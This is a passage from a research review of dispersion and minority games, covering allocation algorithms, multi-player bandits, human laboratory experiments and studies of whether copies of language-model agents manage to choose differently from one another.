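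They do not prove how good the final assignment is, and an example shows why this would be difficult. Suppose Ann values three actions at 10, 9 and 0, and Ben values them at 10, 6 and 6. Carol already has action 2, the only one she wants, which is worth 10 to her. When Ann and Ben collide on action 1, Ann is more likely to give way because her next choice is worth 9, so she thinks she has little to lose. But Carol has that action, so Ann ends up with action 3, which is worth 0 to her. The total is 20, although it would have been 26 if Ben had moved to action 3 instead.

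In tests, such mistakes had little effect on total value. Danassis and colleagues ran ALMA with up to 16,384 agents and as many resources. Its total value was about 11% below that of the best possible assignment when there were few resources and less than 2.5% below when there were 16,384, while a random assignment fell short by up to half. In a simulated city where cars looked for charging stations nearby, ALMA fell short by 1.9% to 12%, compared with 8% to 24% for a method that gives each agent in turn the best station still free. Between 90% and 98% of the cars found a station. Some of the others did not because a car with other options had taken the only station they could reach.

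ALMA assumes that agents cooperate. An agent can get her favourite action more often by pretending she has a lot to lose or by never backing off, and ALMA has no quotas or penalties to prevent this.

### Learning the values

ALMA's agents know what each action is worth to them. Agents without this knowledge face a multi-player bandit problem. Researchers judge solutions by regret, the payoff the best fixed assignment would have earned minus the payoff the agents earned. If regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

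The problem is simplest when an action is worth the same to every agent, because the agents then only need to find the best actions, one for each of them. *An Optimal Algorithm for Multiplayer Multi-Armed Bandits* (Proutiere and Wang, 2019) gives an algorithm for this case with the same regret as the best centrally controlled one. Its agents communicate by colliding on purpose, in a number of rounds that is finite on average.

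If agents value the actions differently, they have to find the best matching of agents to actions. The algorithm in *A Practical Algorithm for Multiplayer Bandits when Arm Means Vary Among Players* (2019) alternates between trying out actions and sharing the results through deliberate collisions, and it drops matchings that can no longer be the best. Its regret is close to logarithmic. But agents can communicate through collisions only if they act in the same rounds, and Arroues-Paykin and colleagues point out that devices in real networks are often inactive.

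*Decentralized Heterogeneous Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Zero Rewards on Collisions* (Magesh and Veeravalli, 2019) comes closest to the general case. Its agents cannot communicate, may value the actions differently, may outnumber the actions and may still earn something when they collide. Its method's regret grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds.

These methods maximise the group's total, so they need obedient agents. In the example of Ann and Ben, Ben would have to accept 8 when he could keep action 1 and earn 9. Xu and colleagues instead design for selfish agents, where those who choose the same action share its value equally. Each agent estimates the values, uses the formula above to work out the equilibrium loads, and visits the actions in that equilibrium one after another in blocks of N rounds. The agents don't all follow the same order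 because each has its own number from 1 to N, which it can get by playing musical chairs at the start.

Xu and colleagues measure each agent's regret against the best choice she could have made in each round, and show that it is logarithmic in the number of rounds. An agent who departs from the algorithm also gains at most a logarithmic amount. If she does so to harm another agent, she loses at least a fixed fraction of the harm, minus another logarithmic amount. But in this model an action is worth the same to every agent. None of these methods deals with agents who are selfish and also value the actions differently, so they do not fully solve the problem that Danassis and Faltings left open.

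### Minority games with graded prizes

In the minority game the two sides are alike and so are the players' values, but the prize can depend on how many win. Li, VanDeemen and Savit (2000), in *The Minority Game with Variable Payoffs*, let each winner's payoff depend on the fraction of players in the minority. In one version the winners split a fixed sum. In others the payoff rose faster than this as the minority shrank, or was higher for larger minorities. The players used strategy tables as in the original game, and each table that listed the winning side was credited with the same amount as a winning player.

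Li and colleagues ran games of 10,000 rounds with 51, 101 and 201 players. A large prize for small minorities hardly changed the curve of volatility against the ratio of histories to players, which still reached its minimum at a ratio of about 0.35, although they had expected that such a prize might change the players' behaviour. The curve stayed substantially the same even when the prize was ten times as large for a minority of one particular size, such as 43 out of 101.

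The players are missing a large gain. Suppose each winner gets the square of the ratio of total players to winners, a payoff that fails the concavity test badly. With 101 players, the group earns 204 per round if 50 players win and 10,201 if only one does. Players who took turns being the only winner would average 101 each per round, compared with 2 at an even split.

Li and colleagues explain why the players never find such an arrangement. A table's score depends on how often it has picked the winning side and how much it would have earned there, added up over the whole game. Taking turns requires a player to lose most rounds on purpose while she waits for her turn, and the scoring doesn't reward that.

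The original game is less volatile than the graded versions only when memories are short. In the original game, a player's two tables often tie after the same history has come up twice, which makes the next split close to even. Graded prizes almost never produce exact ties, so the players crowd onto one side every time that history occurs.

Players' earnings do depend on how strongly the payoff favours small minorities. When it favours them strongly, average wealth is lowest near the ratio at which the group is best coordinated, because minorities are largest there. Otherwise, average wealth is highest near that ratio.

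### When equal turns are not equal payoffs

A rotation can be fair even when some actions are worth more than others. The Kolkata diners who move down the ranking each evening each eat at every restaurant equally often, and since they agree on what each restaurant is worth, they all earn the same over a full cycle. The shared-signal algorithms, which give agents independent draws for each signal value, would also tend to even out earnings if there were enough signal values.

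When agents value the actions differently, taking equal turns can produce unequal payoffs and a lower total. If Ann and Ben alternate on action 1, Ann averages 5.5 per round and Ben 8.5, for a total of 14. If Ann always takes action 1, she earns 10 and Ben earns 8, which is more equal and raises the total to 18. To equalize their payoffs exactly, Ann must take action 1 in four rounds out of five, and each then averages 8.2.

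Such calculations assume that a unit of Ann's payoff is comparable with a unit of Ben's. Suppose Ben's values were 90 and 80 instead of 9 and 8. He would make the same choices in every situation, even those involving risk, and the game would have the same equilibria. But the total would now be larger when Ben has action 1, 91 against 90, and no division of turns could make their payoffs equal, because Ben would always earn at least 80 and Ann at most 10.

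The unit used for each agent's payoffs doesn't affect whether an outcome is an equilibrium or Pareto-efficient. Both dispersed outcomes and taking turns are Pareto-efficient equilibria in any units. The unit does affect the total payoff, the price of anarchy and ALMA, which makes agents give way according to their losses on a common scale.

Choosing a different goal does not avoid comparing agents' payoffs. The algorithm in *Heterogeneous Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits* (2021) can pursue goals other than the sum, such as maximizing the lowest payoff, but that goal still requires someone to determine who earns least. With the original numbers, it also gives Ann action 1, since the lower payoff is then 8 instead of 1.

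One standard of fairness is that no agent should prefer another agent's schedule of actions to her own. Checking it doesn't require measuring the agents' payoffs in a common unit. Taking turns meets the standard because Ann and Ben use each action equally often. If Ann gets action 1 every time, Ben would prefer her schedule because it would give him 9 instead of 8.

If the payoffs are money and Ann and Ben can pay each other, the conflict goes away. Ann takes action 1 in every round and pays Ben 1 each time, so both end up with 9 and the total stays at 18.

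## Do people disperse in experiments?

Unlike the agents in the proofs and simulations so far, people in laboratory experiments choose their own decision rules. Economists seat small groups at computers, have them play a dispersion game many times for real money, and compare their choices with equilibrium.

How well people do in these experiments depends on whether the test is that the totals come close to equilibrium, that individuals settle into fixed roles, or that winnings even out. A group can stay close to an even split while its members keep changing sides, and if they stop changing sides, one of them may lose every round.

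### How close groups come to an even split

Dispersion is easiest to judge in the minority game, because coin flipping and maximal dispersion provide lower and upper benchmarks. In *The Minority Game Unpacked*, Devetag, Pancotto and Brenner (2011) had 108 people play the game in 12 groups of three teams, with three people on each team. Each team acted as a single player and discussed every choice on camera in its own room. In each of the 100 rounds, a team that chose differently from the other two won 0.75 euros to share.

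Three players who flip coins produce a winner in 75% of rounds, while maximal dispersion produces one in every round. The 12 groups produced a winner in 72% to about 96% of rounds, and ten of them did better than coin flipping. The groups learned to disperse as they played. On average, 73% of the first 25 rounds had a winner, no better than chance, but 92% of the last 25 did. Four groups had a winner in every one of the last 25 rounds.

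*Successful strategies in repeated minority games* (Chmura and Pitz, 2006) used larger groups. Nine people chose between road A and road B 100 times, and those on the less crowded road earned a point. In six sessions, each person learned only whether she had won, and in six others she also learned how many people had taken each road. Coin flippers would average 36.3 points, and a constant split of {5,4} would give 44.4. People without the headcount averaged 37.4 points, and people with it averaged 40.8. (The paper's summary line gives 37.89 for the first figure, but its six sessions average 37.39.) Volatility was about 0.85 without the headcount and 0.48 with it, compared with 1 for coin flips and 0.11 for a constant {5,4}.

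Bottazzi and Devetag (2004), in *Coordination and Self-Organization in Minority Games*, had groups of five play 100 rounds. They varied how many past results players could see and how much they learned about one another's choices. In every version the groups did better than coin flippers, who would average 1.56 winners per round out of a possible 2.

In a third design, people submit a complete strategy instead of making one choice at a time. Linde, Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2014), in *Strategies and evolution in the minority game*, collected such strategies for a five-player game and let a computer play them against each other.

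| Experiment | Players | Winners per round with coin flips | Winners per round observed | Most possible | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devetag and colleagues, teams know the winning side | 3 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1 | 27% |
| Devetag and colleagues, teams know every team's choice | 3 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1 | 44% |
| Chmura and Pitz, players know only whether they won | 9 | 3.27 | 3.37 | 4 | 13% |
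| Chmura and Pitz, players also know the headcount | 9 | 3.27 | 3.67 | 4 | 55% |
| Linde and colleagues, submitted strategies | 5 | 1.56 | 1.59 | 2 | 6% |

People who play in person disperse better than they would by flipping coins, though sometimes only slightly, and on average they stay well short of maximal dispersion. The strategies they submitted barely do better than coin flipping.

### What people write down as a strategy

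The participants in the strategy experiment were students in a demanding programme at the University of Amsterdam, many of whom could program. A strategy was a list of conditions based on the last five rounds, each giving a probability of changing sides. In each of five weekly contests, between 32 and 42 students submitted a strategy. The computer ran every possible combination of five strategies for 100 rounds, and the students whose strategies had the five highest average scores won between 15 and 75 euros, or twice that in the last week. Between contests, students could test new strategies against the previous week's entries as often as they liked.

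The average score in the five contests was between 31.1 and 32.3 points per 100 rounds. Coin flippers would average 31.25, and players who always split {3,2} would average 40. But the students were not all submitting coin flips, since individual strategies in the last contest scored from 18.9 to 43.1 points. The best one beat the 40-point average for perfect dispersion, so it must have been exploiting the others.

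The strategy that won the last contest was to change sides only after winning the previous round. This works against people who change after losing, but it fails against copies of itself. If five copies split three to two, the two winners join the other three and nobody wins the next round. Since only winners change sides, nobody ever wins again. When the researchers had each strategy play against four copies of itself, the average score was 23 points, far below that of coin flippers. The students had designed their strategies to beat other people's, and identical strategies crowd together just as identical programs do.

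Practice helped little. Only 61% of new strategies scored higher than the student's old strategy would have in the same contest. Since all the students revised at once, a strategy designed to beat last week's strategies faced different ones this week.

The researchers then ran a simulation that started with equal shares of 107 different student strategies and repeatedly increased the shares of those that scored above average. Within 50 generations, groups split {3,2} in 93% of rounds, and the average strategy changed sides in 8% of rounds instead of about 45%. Four strategies survived all 500 generations, and the most common one made up about 60% of the population. It always stays after a win, and changes with probability 0.2 after losing on a side with three or four players. This is close to the rule of Reents, Metzler and Kinzel. In the students' contests, this strategy had won only a fifth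 prize, in the first week, and the other three survivors had won nothing.

So people can think of rules that disperse a group well, but they don't necessarily recognise that those rules work well. The contest may have made this harder, because a student gained nothing from a good group result unless her own strategy finished in the top five.

### Market entry and route choice

In a market entry game, each player either stays out for a fixed payoff or enters a market where the payoff falls as more players enter. Suppose staying out pays 1 and each of m entrants gets 1 + 2 × (7 − m). With seven entrants, everyone in the market earns 1, the same as outside, and an eighth entrant would earn −1. With six, each entrant earns 3, but a seventh would gain nothing by joining. The game therefore has equilibria with six entrants and with seven.

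The psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported the first such experiment in 1988. The players could not talk to each other, but the average number of entrants was so close to the market's capacity that he said it looked like magic. Later experiments, including those of Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995) and of Erev and Rapoport (1998), found the same. According to Devetag and colleagues, the result holds across different group sizes, entry costs, payoffs for staying out and amounts of information.

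Play close to equilibrium is a poor result for the group here. In the example, three or four entrants would together earn 24 more than they would by staying out, six would earn 12 more, and seven would earn nothing extra. Players who reach equilibrium therefore compete away at least half of the possible gain, and players in these experiments usually do not limit entry to avoid this.

Zwick and Rapoport (2002) studied a game in which the payoff did not fall linearly and players lost much more by missing the equilibrium. In that study, not even the total number of entrants settled at equilibrium.

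Route-choice experiments have no safe option. Players choose between roads that slow down as more people take them, and in equilibrium the travel times are equal. Selten and colleagues (2007) had people choose for 200 rounds. The average number of drivers on each road was very close to equilibrium, but the group was rarely in equilibrium in any one round. The number on each road varied widely from round to round, and this variation did not shrink as players gained experience.

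### Do individuals settle into fixed roles?

In a pure equilibrium nobody has a reason to change sides, but most people in these experiments keep changing. Kets reports that Erev and Rapoport's totals quickly approached equilibrium, while players kept choosing differently from each other and changing their own choices until the end. Drivers choosing routes have a stronger reason to settle, because in equilibrium they all do equally well and any driver who switches does strictly worse, but Selten's drivers also kept switching.

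In Chmura and Pitz's most successful session, the nine players kept dividing almost evenly between the two roads even though individuals often switched. They averaged 43.3 points out of a possible 44.4, so nearly every round must have ended in a {5,4} split. Yet an average of 4.4 players changed road per round, almost as many as if they had all been flipping coins. In nearly every round, about as many players must have switched in one direction as in the other.

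One explanation is that people follow opposite rules. Selten and colleagues found that some drivers left a road after a bad day, while others stayed because they expected everyone else to leave. If a group has similar numbers of both, their reactions partly cancel, as opposite tables do in the strategy-table model. Kets sees support for that model here, because standard learning theories predict that players settle into a pure equilibrium. But Selten and colleagues could not assign 42% of their participants to any rule, so nobody knows how much of the balance this explains.

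People do not simply randomise either. Chmura, Güth and colleagues (2010), in *The Minority of Three-Game*, let players explicitly choose random strategies and gave them new partners after every round, which rules out long-term arrangements. Coin flipping best described only about a quarter of the players. In the team experiment, only 0.6% of people's proposals to their teammates were to choose at random. Teams there repeated their last choice about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flipping, and almost as often after losing as after winning.

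Some groups do settle. Duffy and Hopkins (2005) found that players in a market entry game sorted themselves into steady entrants and steady stayers-out, but only after many rounds and when they could see what each of the others had done. Kets gives a reason why this should be easier in a market entry game than in the minority game. A player who always enters makes the market less attractive to the others, so she benefits from persisting. In the minority game, even if all the other players commit and split evenly, the last one loses on either side, so their commitment doesn't deter her from choosing either one.

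### Do winnings even out?

The team experiment shows who loses out when a minority game does settle. Four of its groups had exactly one winner in each of the last 25 rounds. Devetag and colleagues report how often each team chose side B in those rounds, and with one winner per round, these frequencies determine most of the results.

| Group | Choices of B in the last 25 rounds, by team | Rounds each team won |
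|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 10, 25 | 10, 0, 15 |
| 8 | 0, 24, 15 | 14, 10, 1 |
| 10 | 0, 24, 10 | 9, 15, 1 |
| 9 | 24, 5, 5 | At least 15 for the first team |

In three of the four groups, two teams stayed on opposite sides, so the third could only decide which of them won. This matches the single-round equilibrium that Renault, Scarlatti and Scarsini describe. The best-coordinated groups were thus very unequal. In the fourth group, one team almost always chose side B and won most of the rounds.

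With nine players, Chmura and Pitz found that those who changed road less often earned more in 11 of 12 sessions. The average rank correlation between a player's road changes and her payoff was −0.27 without the headcount and −0.54 with it, where −1 would mean that players who changed more always earned less. They conclude that attempts to do better by switching fail on average, but the link could also run the other way, since someone who is winning has little reason to move. Every {5,4} split is a pure equilibrium, although Chmura and Pitz say that the game has none and suggest this as one reason why the swings persisted. A better candidate is that five of the nine players lose in each of these equilibria and could switch without lowering their payoff.

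People can share winnings by taking turns, at least in very small groups. Kets notes that Helbing and colleagues (2005) found some evidence of this in route-choice games with few players, and players in the two-person experiments of Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers also used simple rotation. Three players seem to find it harder. In the team discussions, nearly 90% of the proposals concerned only the next round and 9% looked further ahead. Of those longer plans, 63% were to stay on one side and 20% were to alternate between the sides. Taking turns among three players requires all three to follow the same schedule, so a team cannot do it by alternating on its own.

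### What more feedback does

Among the kinds of feedback tested, the clearest improvement came from telling players how many had chosen each road. In Chmura and Pitz's experiment, this raised earnings, reduced swings and made players change road less often. A player who knows only that she lost can't tell a {5,4} split from a {9,0} split, so she can't base her chance of switching on the size of the surplus, as players do under Dhar and colleagues' rule.

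Telling players who chose what helps the group less. Bottazzi and Devetag (2007) found in *Competition and Coordination in Experimental Minority Games* that it did not raise the number of winners, whereas showing the results of more past rounds seemed to help. According to Kets, Bottazzi and Devetag's groups did best with a history of intermediate length, and players who could see individual choices changed sides less, especially after a win. In the team experiment, 86% of rounds had a winner when teams saw every team's choice and 82% when they did not, a difference that could easily be chance with six groups in each version.

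Fuller information changed what the teams talked about. When they knew only the winning side, 47% of their arguments concerned their own past results and 40% concerned the other teams. When they could see every choice, the figures were 18% and 67%. They still mostly tried to guess what the others would do next, and only 6% of arguments, up from 2%, dealt with what the others might believe. Devetag and colleagues used only statements that two independent raters had classified alike, and the raters' agreement was slightly below the usual standard.

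Kets points out that several learning models, including the strategy-table model, predict that seeing individual choices makes no difference, because players in those models respond only to results. The sorting that Duffy and Hopkins observed counts against this prediction, but it may reflect strategic signalling rather than learning, since a player cannot show the others that she is committed to entering unless they can see who enters.

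### What small groups and small stakes cannot show

Small groups have the most to gain from coordinating, since 1,001 players who choose by coin flip already get about 98% of the possible wins. A large group could therefore come close to the maximum total even if its members had learned nothing.

Each person also has more influence on the outcome in a small group. If everyone else flips a coin, a player's choice decides which side wins 50% of the time in a group of three, but only about 2.5% of the time in a group of 1,001. Signalling, retaliation and taking turns all require that others notice what one player does, so we can learn little about a city's commuters from two people taking turns.

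The stakes in the team experiment were a few euros. Teams that won at most one of the last 25 rounds earned about 2 euros less per person than an equal share. People may accept a permanent losing role when it costs them 2 euros but resist it when it costs a day's wages. The losing teams may also have stayed put out of boredom or because the session was about to end. Higher stakes might not bring people closer to equilibrium, since Zwick and Rapoport found that costly mistakes moved even the totals away from it.

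The number of groups is a further limit because players in the same group influence each other, so 54 people in six sessions provide only six independent observations. Devetag and colleagues found no significant difference between their teams and the individuals in Bottazzi and Devetag's experiment, and took this as grounds for applying their findings to individuals. But a test with so few groups can easily miss a real difference. In the version with full information, the p-value was 0.061, so a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise only about 6% of the time if teams and individuals played alike.

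A hundred rounds may also be too few. The teams were still improving when their game ended, and Duffy and Hopkins saw players sort themselves only late in their experiment. But Selten's drivers had 200 rounds, and their swings did not shrink.

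## Do language-model agents disperse?

Unlike people in laboratory experiments, who bring different habits to a game, copies of one language model share the same habits. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies now use them as agents, and several agents in one system often run the same model. Copies of a deterministic program cannot disperse, but a language model normally draws each word at random from a list of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draw can vary.

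### Copies that should give different answers

In November 2025, Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 models 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. One version of the task accepted any valid answer, another rewarded subjects for giving the same answer as someone else, and a third rewarded them for giving a different one. Each model answered each question 50 times in every version, and 301 people recruited online answered the same questions. The table shows how often two subjects gave the same answer.

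| | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer will do | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models responded to the reward for differing, but each of the 16 still matched its own copies more often than people matched each other. DeepSeek-R1 matched its copies 11% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 12%, Claude Sonnet 4 26% and GPT-4o 39%. Gemma 3 27B, which hardly changed its answers from one version to the next, matched its copies 93% of the time. Newer models have since superseded all of these.

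The models seem to have understood the task. Most of them discussed choosing an obscure answer in their written reasoning, but their copies often chose the same one. When Ballestero and colleagues had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies matched 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models in the main experiment. A higher temperature also reduced matching, though not to the human level. Telling a model that it was playing against an identical copy lowered the matching rate by only two percentage points.

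In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models payoff tables with two to ten actions and told each that the other player was the same model. A score of 0 matches the payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium, +1 the best joint outcome and −1 the worst joint outcome. In games that reward different choices, several small models, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B, scored below −0.5, which means that copies of the same model usually chose the same action. GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, scored at least 0.86, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, also did far better than the small models.

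Randomness cannot explain such high scores. Two copies that choose independently, with the same probabilities over two actions, make the same choice at least half the time, so they can't come close to the best joint outcome. Something must have distinguished the copies of each newer model. Sinishaw and colleagues write that no player index was available to break the tie, but they queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If the prompt contained those names, Player 1 could take the first action and Player 2 the second.

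They tested only the smaller models in groups of four to six agents. When an action's payoff fell as more agents chose it, two models did better than the equilibrium with two actions, but none did with three.

### Labels and randomness

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests labels directly. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (February 2026) had to collect eight targets in at most ten steps. At each step, both picked a target at the same time without communicating, and they collected their targets only if they had picked different ones. The prompt told each copy to use what both could see to work out how to divide the targets, then take the share its role implied. Yuan and colleagues varied only how the prompt described the role.

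| What distinguished the copies | Success at temperature 0 | Success at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| The labels A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| The labels Leader and Follower | 100% | 99.3% |

Two agents who picked uniformly at random among the remaining targets would finish in time about 98% of the time. The unlabelled copies did so 11.3% of the time at temperature 1, so their choices were far from uniformly random. The prompt probably contributed, since it told each copy to take a particular share and gave no reason to randomise.

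A label does little if the copies have no instructions for using it. With an ordinary prompt and the labels Leader and Follower, the copies succeeded in only 40.7% of trials at a temperature of 0.7. Showing one copy the list of targets in reverse order raised the success rate to 94.7%, because each copy tended to pick the most prominent target in its own list. When both copies had to pick the same target, the same change lowered the success rate from 96.7% to zero.

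### Repeated rounds

Copies that play repeatedly can notice that they keep clashing. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) placed agents around a ring, and each had to choose one of two colours and avoid its neighbours' colours. With three agents, this is the dispersion game for three agents and two actions, and the best possible split is {2,1}. Each agent saw its own and its neighbours' past choices and could leave itself private notes.

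Parsaee and colleagues scored each group from 0, for no improvement on the starting position, to 100, for the best split throughout. GPT-4.1 Nano scored 1.2 in the ring of three because its copies kept switching together. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 72.5, after its copies began to write notes about strategies such as waiting one turn before switching. Agents that chose at random scored 68.8, so o3 was hardly better at reaching the best split, though it was better at staying there. These figures come from five runs of 15 rounds each.

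In a few further trials with three agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all reached the best split. The copies of GPT-5.1 came up with the rule that the agent with the smallest identification number should switch, which was possible because the prompt numbered the agents. Another model, o3-mini, kept failing without help but succeeded in two of three trials when its prompt included notes from a successful o3 run. Newer models have since superseded all of these.

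*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) placed 20 copies of GPT-4o, another superseded model, on a grid with a bar at its centre. The copies could move around and talk to others nearby. The prompt set no goal, but agents inside the bar learned from it whether the bar was comfortable. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside. Over ten runs, the number inside settled slightly above 12. The experiment shows little about silent, identical agents, because the copies could negotiate and differed from the start in where they stood, and later in what they remembered and had heard.

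Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had three or four agents each decide, without communicating, whether to go to a bar. An agent gained 1 if it went and the bar was not overcrowded, or if it stayed at home and the bar was overcrowded, and lost 1 otherwise. With four agents and two places, the bar was overcrowded in 72.5% of rounds when the agents ran larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and in 53.8% when they ran smaller ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku). Newer models have since replaced all six.

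Mori and Johnson compare these figures with agents who each go with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents. Such agents would overcrowd the bar in 31% of rounds in this game, and in 26% with three agents and one place. But the prompt asked the models to maximise their own payoffs, and staying at home gives a higher payoff on a crowded night. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium for four agents and two places, each agent goes with a probability of about 0.65 and the bar is overcrowded in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to this prediction for selfish agents, and only the larger ones clearly overcrowded the bar more often.

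Even that difference may not come from model size. Mori and Johnson caution that their 43 runs also varied the personalities written into the prompts, the group size and the method of adding randomness. With three agents and one place, the larger models overcrowded the bar in 25% of rounds when all the prompts described a cautious person, and in 89% when they all described an optimist.

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, ran a 20-round El Farol game with ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an older small model. Each copy received a summary of the last round, and some were also linked to particular other copies, whose past choices they could see. The group's payoff tended to be lower when there were more links. The copies moved away from whatever they saw others doing, so copies that saw the same choices tended to move together.

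### A stronger model against a weaker one

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, asked whether a better model still has an edge once many players use it. They ran minority games with 11 agents, some using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The same prompt gave each agent the last three winning sides, its own recent choices and payoffs, and its score. Agents were not told which model the others used. Winners gained 1 and losers lost 1. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the results cover the last 50.

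Before the experiment, Chong and colleagues worked out what to expect. Suppose that after a certain history, the weaker agents lean towards side A, so each chooses A with probability 1/2 + ε. Each stronger agent chooses B with probability q. On average, a weaker agent then adds 2ε to A's lead and a stronger one subtracts 2q − 1. If a share f of the agents are stronger, the two effects cancel when 2ε(1 − f) = (2q − 1)f, which gives

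f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

Below this share, most agents usually choose A, so the stronger agents win by choosing B. Above it, the stronger agents make B the majority choice and lose, unless some of them choose A.

Games with only weaker agents gave an ε of 0.039, and games with a single stronger agent gave a q of 0.737. With these values, the formula gives an f* of 0.14, or between one and two agents out of 11. The table shows the stronger model's edge, its average payoff per round minus the weaker model's.

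| Stronger agents | Share | Measured edge | Predicted if they all react alike | Predicted if they share the smaller side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.18 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | 0.55 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The measured edge disappears at a share of about 0.13 and is a clear loss at 0.55. Groups made up entirely of the stronger model did worst, with an average payoff of −0.40, or about 3.3 winners per round. Groups of only the weaker model had about 4.1 winners out of a possible 5, about as many as if the agents had flipped coins.

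These results come from a pilot with only one pair of models and one prompt. Most settings had three runs, and those with six or 11 stronger agents had two. The lone agent's edge of +0.11 has a standard error of 0.13, so it could be chance. The prediction for f* is also imprecise, with a 95% range of 0.07 to 0.25. The loss at six stronger agents is based on two runs, with edges of −0.25 and −0.41.

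Six agents out of 11 who choose alike are the majority whatever the others do, so the loss doesn't show that the stronger model was good at predicting the crowd. Chong and colleagues calculated that the stronger agents' edge at six agents would be −0.28, almost the same as in the table, if they shared a rule unrelated to the crowd's lean. In a direct check, the stronger agents opposed the crowd's lean 54% of the time, between the 50% expected from an unrelated rule and the 60% expected from agents who read the crowd.

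### The private random number

Chong and colleagues then gave every agent a private random number between 0 and 1 in each round and told it to use the number as it liked. The average correlation between two stronger agents' choices fell from 0.24 to 0.01 when there were two stronger agents and from 0.25 to 0.09 when there were six, but hardly changed when there were three. The edge did not return. It was −0.04 with one stronger agent, −0.04 with two, +0.03 with three and −0.24 with six, though the last figure comes from a single run.

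The agents often wrote about the number without acting on it. The weaker agents mentioned it in 88% of their explanations, but their choices matched the obvious rule of choosing A when the number is below one half only 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The stronger agents' choices matched it 58% of the time.

Randomising at a constant rate would not have solved the problem. In the theoretical model, stronger agents keep an edge only if they replace enough of their choices with coin flips, and the fraction they must replace rises with their share of the group. With the estimates above, that fraction is about 26% when two of the 11 agents are stronger and 86% when six are. At 86%, the stronger model's judgement hardly affects what its agents do.

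### Alike reasoning or the prompt?

The usual explanation for such crowding is that copies of one model read the same history and draw the same conclusion. In Chong and colleagues' games, the choices of any two stronger agents had a correlation of 0.16 to 0.25, while those of the weaker agents were almost uncorrelated. Small correlations matter because they add up across every pair of agents. With 11 agents, volatility is 1 plus ten times the average correlation, so a correlation of 0.16 raises it from 1 to 2.6, the value Chong and colleagues observed in groups using only the stronger model. With 1,001 agents, the same correlation would raise it to 161.

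Mori and Johnson give the same explanation for their overcrowded bars, but their data fit it less well. Within groups whose prompts all described the same personality, the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round, even when the bar was overcrowded 89% of the time. Each agent went too often, but the agents did not swing back and forth together. This is also a shared tendency, but it comes from a common bias, which the wording of the prompt can produce, and does not require the agents to react alike to the past.

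Prompts and settings clearly affect how much copies crowd. Yuan and colleagues raised success from 40.7% to 99.3% by changing only the instructions on how to reason. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents sharing a network tended to cooperate when the prompt covered several rounds and did not frame the game as zero-sum, and that results depend on the prompt and the model. However, prompts cannot explain the difference between Chong and colleagues' two models, because both received the same one. And if all copies receive the same prompt, it cannot guarantee that they choose differently in a single round. Yuan and colleagues prove that two such copies choosing among eight targets will clash with a probability of at least one in eight.

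Using different models is a partial remedy, since Ballestero and colleagues found that two different models gave the same answer much less often than two copies of one model. This remedy may become less effective as models improve. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) compared the trading decisions of seven models in 64 market scenarios. After removing the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the study found that the remainder was more alike in pairs of models with higher general ability scores, whether or not the same company had made both. This evidence is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs.

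More capable models appear better at using a label or number that distinguishes them from one another, as GPT-5.1 did, but they may also act more alike without one. The newest models in these experiments, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, played only single-round, two-player games. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since.

The rules of the game can also spread out agents that start by choosing alike. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes simulations of a freight market in which language-model agents choose carriers for their clients' goods. In every simulation, most agents picked the same carrier on the first day, before there was any history. Once a limit on each carrier's capacity took effect, the excess customers moved to other carriers within days.
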